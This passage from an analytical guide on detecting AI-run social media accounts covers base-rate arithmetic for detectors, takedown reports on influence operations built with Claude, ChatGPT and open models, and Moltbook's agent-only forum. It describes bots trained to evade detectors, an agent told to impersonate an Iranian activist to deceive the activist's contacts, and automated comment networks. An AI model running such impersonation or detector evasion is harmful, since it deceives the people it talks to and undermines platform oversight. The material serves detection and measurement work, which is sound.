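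Artificial social media conversations may be slightly easier to recognize. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a real Reddit discussion next to an artificial one on the same topic. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 66% when GPT-4o had written the artificial discussion and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The most accurate participants mostly mentioned style, such as a lack of sarcasm or too much formality. The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas, so a more careful operator might fool more people.

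Talking to an account does not necessarily reveal whether an AI runs it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which small groups of middle school pupils chatted with an equal number of AI agents impersonating them, then voted on who was AI. On the first day, 79% of the pupils' votes correctly identified AI agents. On the second day, 87% did, even though the agents had more personal information to work with, but the evidence for an improvement is statistically weak. The pupils had moved from judging style to using knowledge they shared and the agents lacked.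 For example, one asked what colour the wall was. The scores somewhat overstate the pupils' ability, because they knew that half the participants were AI. With three pupils and three agents, a pupil choosing at random among the other five participants would be right 60% of the time in the first round. Asking about shared knowledge is still useful for moderators of small communities whose members know each other, but it is much less useful among strangers, who lack that knowledge.

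*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like a real platform. It analysed five days on a test network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots, which learned by trial and error to gain influence while evading a detector. Participants could report suspects each day, with a bonus for accuracy. When the researchers pooled the reports and gave more weight to better reporters, about two thirds of the accounts they flagged were bots, but they caught only half of the bots. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots. They did not improve over the five days, probably in part because they never learned whether their reports were right.

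Existing AI detectors performed close to chance on the same accounts, and one classified every account as a bot. People and detectors tended to flag different accounts. Combining their judgments worked better than using either alone, after the detectors had been trained on data from the experiment. The bots learned when to post, follow and like, so the experiment does not test how well a language model can write.

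### What a flag is worth

Most of these tests used roughly equal numbers of humans and bots. Real platforms presumably have far more humans, so a larger share of the accounts a detector flags there would be human. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are AI-run, and that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human accounts (its false positive rate). It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 AI-run accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

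If only 0.1% of the accounts are AI-run, the same detector flags 900 of them and 9,990 humans, so about 8% of its flags are correct. The share of all accounts that are AI-run is called the base rate, and a detector's score means little without it. The table applies the same calculation to the error rates from the two studies of account data, generously assuming that the detectors would do as well on a live platform.

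| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% are AI-run | Flags that are right if 0.1% are AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| Same, but stricter | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues, fox8 data | 98.7% | 1.8% | 36% | 5% |
| Katyal, account history | 88.2% | 3.4% | 21% | 3% |

So a detector reported as 98% accurate in a paper could be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. The second row shows that reducing false positives helps far more than catching the last few bots, although in practice a stricter setting also misses more bots.

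Yang and Menczer averaged the OpenAI detector's scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 accounts from the humans in their dataset. When they applied this threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, or 41%. They checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

User reports have the same weakness. In the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, where 26% of all accounts were bots, 47% of the accounts with exactly one report were bots. If people reported at the same rates on a platform where 1% of accounts were bots, only about 2% of the accounts with one report would be bots. With four reports it would be about 15%, although that figure is based on only seven accounts.

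A second check on the flagged accounts greatly reduces false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first example, a second detector with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the first detector's, would keep 8,100 of the 9,000 AI-run accounts and only 99 of the 9,900 humans, so almost 99% of the remaining flags would be right. But two text detectors will often both flag the same human, such as someone who learned English at school and writes carefully. Sign-up records or links to other accounts are a better second check on a text detector because they don't depend on writing style.

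### Estimating how many there are

A detector that is too unreliable to justify removing anyone can still help count AI-run accounts, because its errors can be subtracted if their rates are known. The flagged share of a platform consists of the AI-run accounts that the detector catches and the humans it wrongly flags. Specificity is the share of humans it correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false positive rate. In symbols:

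flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the detector flagged 18,900 of a million accounts, or 1.89%. The calculation is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 1.0%, which is the correct answer.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If specificity is 98.5% instead of 99%, the same 1.89% of flagged accounts implies that only about 0.44% are AI-run, less than half as many. If it is 98%, the result is slightly below zero, meaning that false alarms alone could account for every flag. Few people measure specificity that precisely. If a team tests its detector on 1,000 accounts it knows to be human and gets ten false alarms, the actual false positive rate could easily be anywhere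 from about 0.5% to 1.8%, allowing for chance. The estimate of AI-run accounts then ranges from about 1.6% down to 0.1%. When AI-run accounts are rare, testing on a large sample of confirmed humans improves the estimate more than using a more sophisticated detector.

Such a sample can come from old text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) ran its classifier on documents in two languages from 2021 and 2021–2022, before modern language models were publicly available, so any flag had to be a mistake. On full texts, the classifier made one mistake in each language. A platform could do the same with posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That sample would leave out everyone who has joined since, and writing habits change, so it would be worth adding some newer accounts whose owners the platform has verified in another way.

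Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a platform can test its detector only on AI-run accounts it knows about, which are likely to be the easier ones to detect. If the detector in the example catches 50% of AI-run accounts rather than 90%, the estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. Overestimating sensitivity therefore makes the estimate too low, the opposite of the effect of overlooking false positives.

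Wang and colleagues repeat a well-known 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. The estimate predates ChatGPT and covers automation of any kind, so it doesn't measure how many accounts are AI-run today. Estimating the share of bots also requires knowing how often the detector wrongly flags humans. When a detector catches 90% of bots and flags 12% of all accounts, the true bot share is about 8% if it wrongly flags 5% of humans, but only 2.5% if it wrongly flags 10%. Without error rates measured on the same kind of accounts, a published bot share is best read as the share of accounts that a program flagged. None of the studies here supports an estimate of the share of accounts on any major platform that are AI-run.

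### The networks nobody found

Meta is more optimistic about detection than the academic results suggest. It reported in August 2026 that every covert network it had disrupted and described in that half-year used generative AI in some way. It still judged that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations", because it had found these networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which AI does not easily disguise.

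Meta's report is subject to survivorship bias. It can describe only the networks Meta found, so it would read the same if its methods had missed ten others. Meta also told Canadian members of parliament, as recorded on openparliament.ca, that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year and had identified over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage excludes any fake accounts Meta failed to disable. A low number of user reports wouldn't show that few fake accounts go undetected either, since participants in the test network never reported almost half of the bots.

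Despite this objection, Meta's finds show that using AI is not enough to hide a network, though a few years ago it was reasonable to fear that it would be. The 575,000 stored accounts were mostly dormant, so Meta must have used something other than their posts to find them. Meta also has sign-up and device records that academic researchers don't have, which could explain much of the difference between its results and theirs. But the company has an interest in reassuring people, and it qualifies its own judgement by saying that it has not yet seen extensive use of agents that plan and adapt on their own, and that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite".

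Measuring the share of AI-run accounts that a platform catches requires an independent count of the total. An experiment on Reddit by University of Zurich researchers happened to provide one in 2025, and the site's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts used. A platform could measure its own detection rate by letting an outside team run a known number of harmless test accounts and counting how many its staff detect.

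Regulators could also estimate the number of networks by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The platform has found half of the researchers' networks. If it has also found half of all networks, there are about 80 in total, including 30 that neither side has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but networks that are hard for one team to find are probably hard for the other too, so the real number is likely to be higher than 80.

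## Reading the record of covert campaigns

Most public knowledge of covert AI-run accounts comes from takedown reports, which companies publish after removing an influence operation. These reports usually give the number of accounts, the country they came from and an estimate of their reach. Readers can compare two reports more reliably if they know what each company could see, how it decided that software was acting without people, and what it counted as reach.

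### What each company can see

A model developer can see an operation while its staff are still preparing it, through their prompts, drafts and standing instructions, and sometimes their own explanation of what the work is for. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it loses this view once an operation goes live, and then relies on public searches and on information from other companies and researchers.

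A platform such as Meta can count an account's followers and trace its links to other accounts, but it doesn't normally see the operator's prompts, so it has to infer whether a person read a comment before the account posted it. Journalists depend on what investigators and officials tell them, often anonymously.

AI developers' reports usually provide the best evidence about autonomy, while platforms' reports usually provide the best evidence about audiences. Even a developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in their work.

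### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed six categories for comparing influence operations, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use them to rate reach. Investigators can rarely measure changed opinions while a campaign is running, but they can see whether its message has spread. A breakout occurs when people outside the operation carry the message from where the operators planted it into a new community.

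| Category | Definition | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A 2017 campaign on Polish Twitter that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was dead within hours |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-China network on three platforms whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on them, but no mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
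| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets by two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which senior staff resigned |

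A category describes an operation at one moment, so a campaign can move up the scale and back down. It also measures only potential impact. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The operation was still Category Six because of the danger beforehand.

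Nimmo designed the scale partly as an alternative to large audience figures. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's material on Facebook. That number excluded other platforms and did not measure how often each person saw a post or how much of the spread came from fake accounts.

### Four campaigns built with Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Four of them show how differently operators use the same model. The levels of human review below follow the earlier five-level scale, from 1, where a person writes everything, to 5, where nobody reviews the output.

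LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to produce articles for about 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts on X posted comments and spread the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Many were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. The agency changed its political positions to suit whoever was paying. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which helped Anthropic recognise them as a single operation.

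The agency's software generated and published articles automatically, so they probably belong at level 4. The 250 accounts can't be placed on the scale because Anthropic's description doesn't establish who or what wrote the comments. Anthropic rates the operation Category Two. The operation published plenty of material on its own sites and on X, but there was no evidence that anyone outside the network was spreading it.

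The Malaysian operation had more accounts but needed less writing. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site named Malaysia Pulse, and fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. It used census and voting data to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude helped build the software, including a control panel for setting how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million views.

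People chose the targets and quantities, and software did the rest, which fits level 4. But much of the accounts' work was to raise counts such as views, so there was often no message for a person to review. Readers of the phrase "1,000 AI accounts" may therefore wrongly imagine a thousand personas arguing with voters. Anthropic also rates this operation Category Two.

One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District ran a program named fake_news_3.py that prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a script scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", targeted rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in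 2024.

Anthropic describes the pipeline as semi-autonomous with minimal human oversight. A month's delay gave the operator time to watch each video, but the pipeline apparently didn't require this, so level 4 is the best guess. The program was much simpler than an agent because it kept making the same kind of request and didn't adapt to what viewers said.

The Bangladesh rating is harder to accept. Anthropic chose Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Nimmo's definition also requires breakouts, and Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience outside those accounts. Category Three would be right if independent people ran the channels and picked up the videos on their own; otherwise the campaign belongs in Category Two. Anthropic uses similar grounds to give the same rating to a network of about 300 accounts that it links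 to officials of the United Arab Emirates, so its Category Three is best read as a maximum.

The last of the four operations involved live conversation. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. Members shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files held instructions, approved sources and banned words. One member had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts to copy a real activist's style, told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to discuss politics with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

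The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee and several layers of reviewers approved material, so what the group published may have been at level 2 or 3. For the conversations, Anthropic uses the phrase "AI-assisted account", which could mean that a person approved every reply or that the agent answered alone. They could therefore be anywhere from level 2 to level 4.

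Anthropic rates this operation Category Two because the group distributed its material through its own media and amplifier accounts. But the rating is nearly irrelevant to the conversations, since someone in Iran who confides in a false friend can be seriously harmed even if nobody else sees the exchange. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits when applied to others.

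### Synthetic personas and automated comments

Some covert networks that Meta found using generative AI used it for little more than profile pictures, so its presence alone doesn't show that models were running the accounts. Two of the practices Meta describes come closer to having a model run an account.

Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic persona" for an invented person whose operator generates matching photos and videos, a biography, and supporting material such as research articles or graphics. One Russian network used such personas. In a separate campaign before Armenia's 2026 election, a probably AI-generated persona named Ani, presented as a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan, offered Armenians in Germany "honest opinions". Looking for a second photo or signs of a life outside the account is less likely to expose this kind of persona. Such a persona isn't evidence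 of autonomy, though, because a person could have written all of Ani's posts.

The other practice is automated commenting, which Meta found in an Israeli network that it believes worked for several paying clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and political activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. In an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of fake accounts used an AI company's model to write comments suited to each post, so that the main accounts would look popular and reach more people.

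The comments were probably at level 4, since Meta describes such systems as needing minimal human intervention for each item. A human might have written for the "mother" accounts.

About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed a Page. The 1,044 removed Instagram accounts could make up less than half a percent of the Instagram followers, so nearly all of those followers came from elsewhere. They might include fake or abandoned accounts from outside the network, and following an account doesn't mean believing it. Still, this is a much larger potential audience than Anthropic's examples suggest, though it shouldn't all be credited to AI comments. Another network, which Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians, gained about 184,200 Page followers with the help of roughly $21,400 of advertising, while the Israeli network spent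 only about $100.

### Campaigns run by agents from start to finish

In September 2026 the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns that seemed to need even fewer people. US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating the messages. Anyone can download these models for free and run them on a private computer, where no developer can read the prompts or ban the user.

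Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two others to private Israeli companies. The officials spoke anonymously, so it is hard for outsiders to check how they established that the agents were acting alone.

A syndicated copy of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes the campaigns as crude. It says the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta had probably reported the same campaign three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a group of Instagram meme accounts with about 79,400 followers, whose operators also tagged journalists and politicians. The operators asked prominent people and news outlets to collaborate on content, without success. Meta called the campaign's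 reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited".

Axios found the size of the following notable but the tactics not especially new, while the *Times* called the campaigns the first of their kind. Both can be right, because replacing staff with agents changes a great deal for the operator, but the memes may still look familiar to the Americans who see them.

A US security official told the *Times* that agents run by IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming election and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that the company runs influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), he said it was testing how people could misuse the Chinese model DeepSeek, in order to improve detection. He also said that IntelEye had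 bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked and their comments had not raised engagement much.

If Sellek's account is accurate, people rather than agents obtained the accounts, so at least this campaign was not fully automated. Posting on both sides would suit a test, but it would also suit an attempt to inflame an argument. Even if IntelEye was running a test, Israelis who met these accounts before an election could not tell who was behind them. Counting every account the company bought, rather than only those in use, would have made the operation look ten times as large.

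Agents that open their own accounts do not seem to be common yet. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that analyses online manipulation, found that X accounts it attributes to Russian and Chinese operators halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. It concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. However, the company could count only the accounts it recognised.

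### Where the larger audiences came from

The highest ratings in these reports went to operations that depended on people and established media. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a report on one Russian and one Iranian campaign. It rated the Russian one Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet that campaign's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material.

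The Russian operators worked through a supposed research centre in Latin America, which they seem to have controlled under the invented name Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the local staff apparently did not know who employed them, and that much of what the centre published was their own original research. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines.

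Anthropic gave its highest rating among these cases, Category Four, to an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator there used Claude to produce scripts and posts, and a radio station broadcast the content daily on FM. Anthropic found that campaigns generally reached their largest real audiences when state media distributed the material.

OpenAI's other 2026 cases were mostly less successful, or less automated than their size suggests:

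- OpenAI rated a China-related cluster it called "Tech and Tariffs" Category One, with no evidence of breakout.
- OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate some of the work as well as for posts.
- A Russian-origin operation promoted a supposed institute of world experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of material from elsewhere on the internet, which takes no AI.
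- A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had it edit status reports on a wider effort that OpenAI called "resource-intensive". That effort included thousands of fake accounts, some of which reported dissidents' accounts to platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).

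Automation is spreading, from software that writes batches of stories to agents that run accounts. But Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and a Kenyan operation that ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50 reached only Category One. The simplest explanation is that models make posts easier to produce but don't supply an audience, which a radio station or a politician already has. The reports cover too few cases to prove this, and fake accounts can sometimes gather large followings of their own, as the Israeli and Iranian networks on Instagram did.

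### Why published reach can be too low or too high

Early removal is one reason to be careful with low ratings. Anthropic stopped the French agency's operation before it could build a real audience, so its Category Two rating doesn't measure how far it would have spread in another year. A developer also has trouble tracking its model's text once someone edits it, translates it or reads it aloud. When Anthropic looked for material that Russian state-media workers had produced with Claude, its matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that aired. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude.

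Developers also miss campaigns that run on downloaded models, and these may be the most autonomous ones. Platforms can miss readers outside their own services. For example, Meta counts followers on Facebook and Instagram, but not people who see a screenshot shared in a private group elsewhere. Any company can look more competent by stressing that it stopped an operation early, while the audience was small.

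The record can also exaggerate covert campaigns. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. Catching a frightening case also makes a company look vigilant. Operators exaggerate to impress clients and superiors, and their records can end up as evidence. In the Malaysian case, the operator's control panel showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. Even genuine platform counts can include engagement that the operation manufactured. A comment thread under one of the "mother" accounts might look like a lively public debate even though one office in Israel had generated most of it.

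None of these numbers measures a change in opinion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can establish influence only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Takedown reports almost never include such a comparison. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) also leaves open whether these campaigns affect public opinion, even though generative AI can increase their quantity and quality.

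A regulator with access to both AI developers and social platforms could at least measure reach better. It could ask the developer for the text and dates of an operation's drafts, then ask the platforms for the number of views on matching posts, excluding views from accounts in the same network. For the Bangladeshi videos, that would show whether rural voters watched them.

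## Interpreting behaviour on agent-only networks

On an agent-only network, a social platform where only AI agents are meant to post, a person may be behind a post that looks like an agent's own idea. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote there in topic groups called submolts, and humans are only supposed to read.

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after directing an AI assistant to write its code. A screenshot on Willison's weblog shows how agents first joined. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the owner posted on X to prove ownership. The agent then posted through the site's API, which lets programs use the site without its visible pages.

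Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that the site's open database let anyone post as any agent. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could also edit existing posts, and said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

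Moltbook went offline, repaired the database and reset every agent's key. In February it added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, but a person can pass by having a model solve it. On 10 March Meta said it was buying the site and hiring Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The site is still running.

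### Registered, active and independently operated agents

On 6 June 2026, Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which only 206,839 had a human-verified owner. A registered agent is only a database entry, and at first nothing stopped one person from creating thousands with a short program. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that the 1.5 million agents registered by the end of January belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 agents each.

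An active agent is one that posted or commented during the period a study covers. Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, counted 55,932 active agents in the first two weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 in a much larger collection of posts.

Nobody has a good count of agents whose operators run only one. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts on X. An earlier version of Li's paper gives the same number of owners for 22,020 active agents, or little more than one agent per owner, so most of the mass-registered agents apparently never posted. But 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and 31% of the agents had numbered names such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2, so some people probably held several accounts. That would put the number of independent operators below 18,651.

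Agreement among agents should be measured by the number of operators who hold a view, not the number of agents that express it. If one person gives 500 agents the same instructions, their agreement reflects only that person's opinion.

### Checking a striking post

In *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects that some owners tell their agents to post whatever they want, some name a topic, and some supply the exact words. He also argues that people can't have written everything, because too many comments appeared too quickly.

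1. Did a human prompt it? Start by confirming that the post exists, since Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that were never on the site. Then ask the operator for the persona file and recent instructions. Moltbook's own instruction file may also be the source, because it suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". For posts from before the repair, someone may have altered the stored text.
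2. Does it recur? Look for the same idea from agents with different owners and in different words. Counting similar posts is not enough. In an early analysis that Li cites, about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates.
3. Did other agents answer, and did their answers deal with what the post said? In the same analysis, more than 93% of comments received no reply.
4. Did it change what agents did? An agent that agrees to use a secret language has only written a sentence. Better evidence would be a later message in that language which another agent acted on correctly, or a new entry in an agent's saved checklist.

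A post that a person told an agent to write is mainly evidence about that person. If an agent wrote a post without being told to, but nobody answered and nothing changed, the post shows what the model tends to write. A researcher could learn that more easily by prompting the model directly.

### Li's timing method

Outsiders can rarely see an operator's instructions, so Li looked for signs of prompting in the times of an agent's posts. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, whose timer woke them at set intervals. An agent left to its timer should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will do so at odd moments and break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

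coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation is a measure of how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Here are two invented accounts that each posted five times in sixteen hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
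|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamplight | 4 h, 4.5 h, 3.5 h, 4 h | 4 h | 0.41 h | 0.10 |
| Gravel | 10 min, 20 min, 30 min, 15 h | 4 h | 7.3 h | 1.8 |

Lamplight's gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0 hours. The squares of these differences add to 0.5. Dividing by three, one less than the number of gaps, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.41 hours. Gravel has the same mean, but its one long silence makes its standard deviation almost twice the mean.

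Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. Lamplight would be autonomous and Gravel human-influenced. The calculation uses only posts, because an agent may comment immediately when somebody mentions it. It also ignores gaps of less than a second and requires at least five posts, which excluded 82% of the agents. Of the remaining 9,838, 15.3% were autonomous, 29.9% mixed and 54.8% human-influenced.

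Li then searched for the first agent to post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous and compared how common each theme was before and after the site's shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post on it | Factor by which its share of posts fell |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism, the crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 |
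| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2 |
| "My human" as a name for the owner | Too few posts to classify | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6 |

None of the six viral stories began with an agent that Li's method classed as autonomous. Li concludes that the stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li also thinks people were probably behind the hostility to humans, because it declined sharply once owners had to reconnect their agents. People had a motive to stage such posts, since a cryptocurrency launched alongside Moltbook rose by more than 1,800% in a day.

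### Where the timing method is weak

An agent can post irregularly without any human prompting. If it wakes exactly every four hours but posts on a random one in four visits, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will, over a long period, be the square root of 1 − 1/4, or about 0.87, which Li would class as mixed. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. A selective agent that posts more on busy days could easily exceed 1.0, especially one like the flour mill's baking helper, which finds nothing to answer on most visits.

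Zerhoudi and colleagues found automated agents that acted at irregular intervals. This was true of 99 of the 100 most active agents in their data, with median gaps below four minutes and often below one. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A person may have started these programs, but nobody prompted each action, so irregular timing does not reliably indicate human prompting. The figures do not directly test Li's method, because these accounts were unusually busy and Li excludes comments and the shortest gaps.

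Li's main support for the method is the shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the agents posting were irregular, which Li takes to mean that people were prompting them. But owners of scheduled agents also had to reconnect them, so a quick return is evidence of an attentive owner and not necessarily of a prompted post. Li also compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9% from the earlier version of the paper. The later version's figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller. Elsewhere, Li reports that scheduled agents resumed before human-operated ones, which is the opposite result.

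Even the length of the shutdown is in doubt. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. The comparison of themes before and after the shutdown depends on those times. Four accounts also have 101 comments dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

More data changed several findings. The earlier version covered ten days, required only three posts per agent, and classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous. Three posts leave two gaps, and the coefficient of variation of two gaps cannot exceed about 1.4, however erratically the account posts, so short histories tend to look regular. The earlier version also reported that irregular agents more often had suspicious owners and promotional content, which would have been good independent support for the classification, but that relationship practically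 disappeared in the larger dataset. Autonomous agents' threads attracted more comments than those of human-influenced agents in the earlier version, but fewer in the later one.

The claim about viral posts has separate problems. Li traced each theme to its earliest keyword match, and the keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, not the announcement that made headlines. A theme's decline after the shutdown also does not show that humans wrote the posts. Of the four themes that Li attributes to people, three declined less than "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instruction file. Some of these themes may have declined because they were no longer new.

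Li's general conclusion may still be right, but Stewart's tracing of specific screenshots supports it better than the timing does. An integrity team could treat regular timing as fair evidence that an account runs on a schedule. Irregular timing should count for little until someone tests the method on agents whose prompting is known, which Li also recommends.

### What the larger studies found

Other researchers have asked how the agents behave as a group, regardless of who prompted them. De Marzo and colleagues, in a paper revised in October 2026, report many of the patterns found in human communities. A few agents and posts get most of the activity, and attention to a post fades much as it does among people. One difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than comments, so a post with ten times as many comments had fewer than ten times as many upvotes. The agents' checklist could explain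 this, since the agents ignored mere advice to upvote.

Studies of who replies to whom find much less human-like behaviour. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second had commented back in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. In the earlier version, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit, which is a fairer comparison than social networks in general. It also found that exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way, and that Moltbook's communities differed less from one another in what they discussed than Reddit's did.

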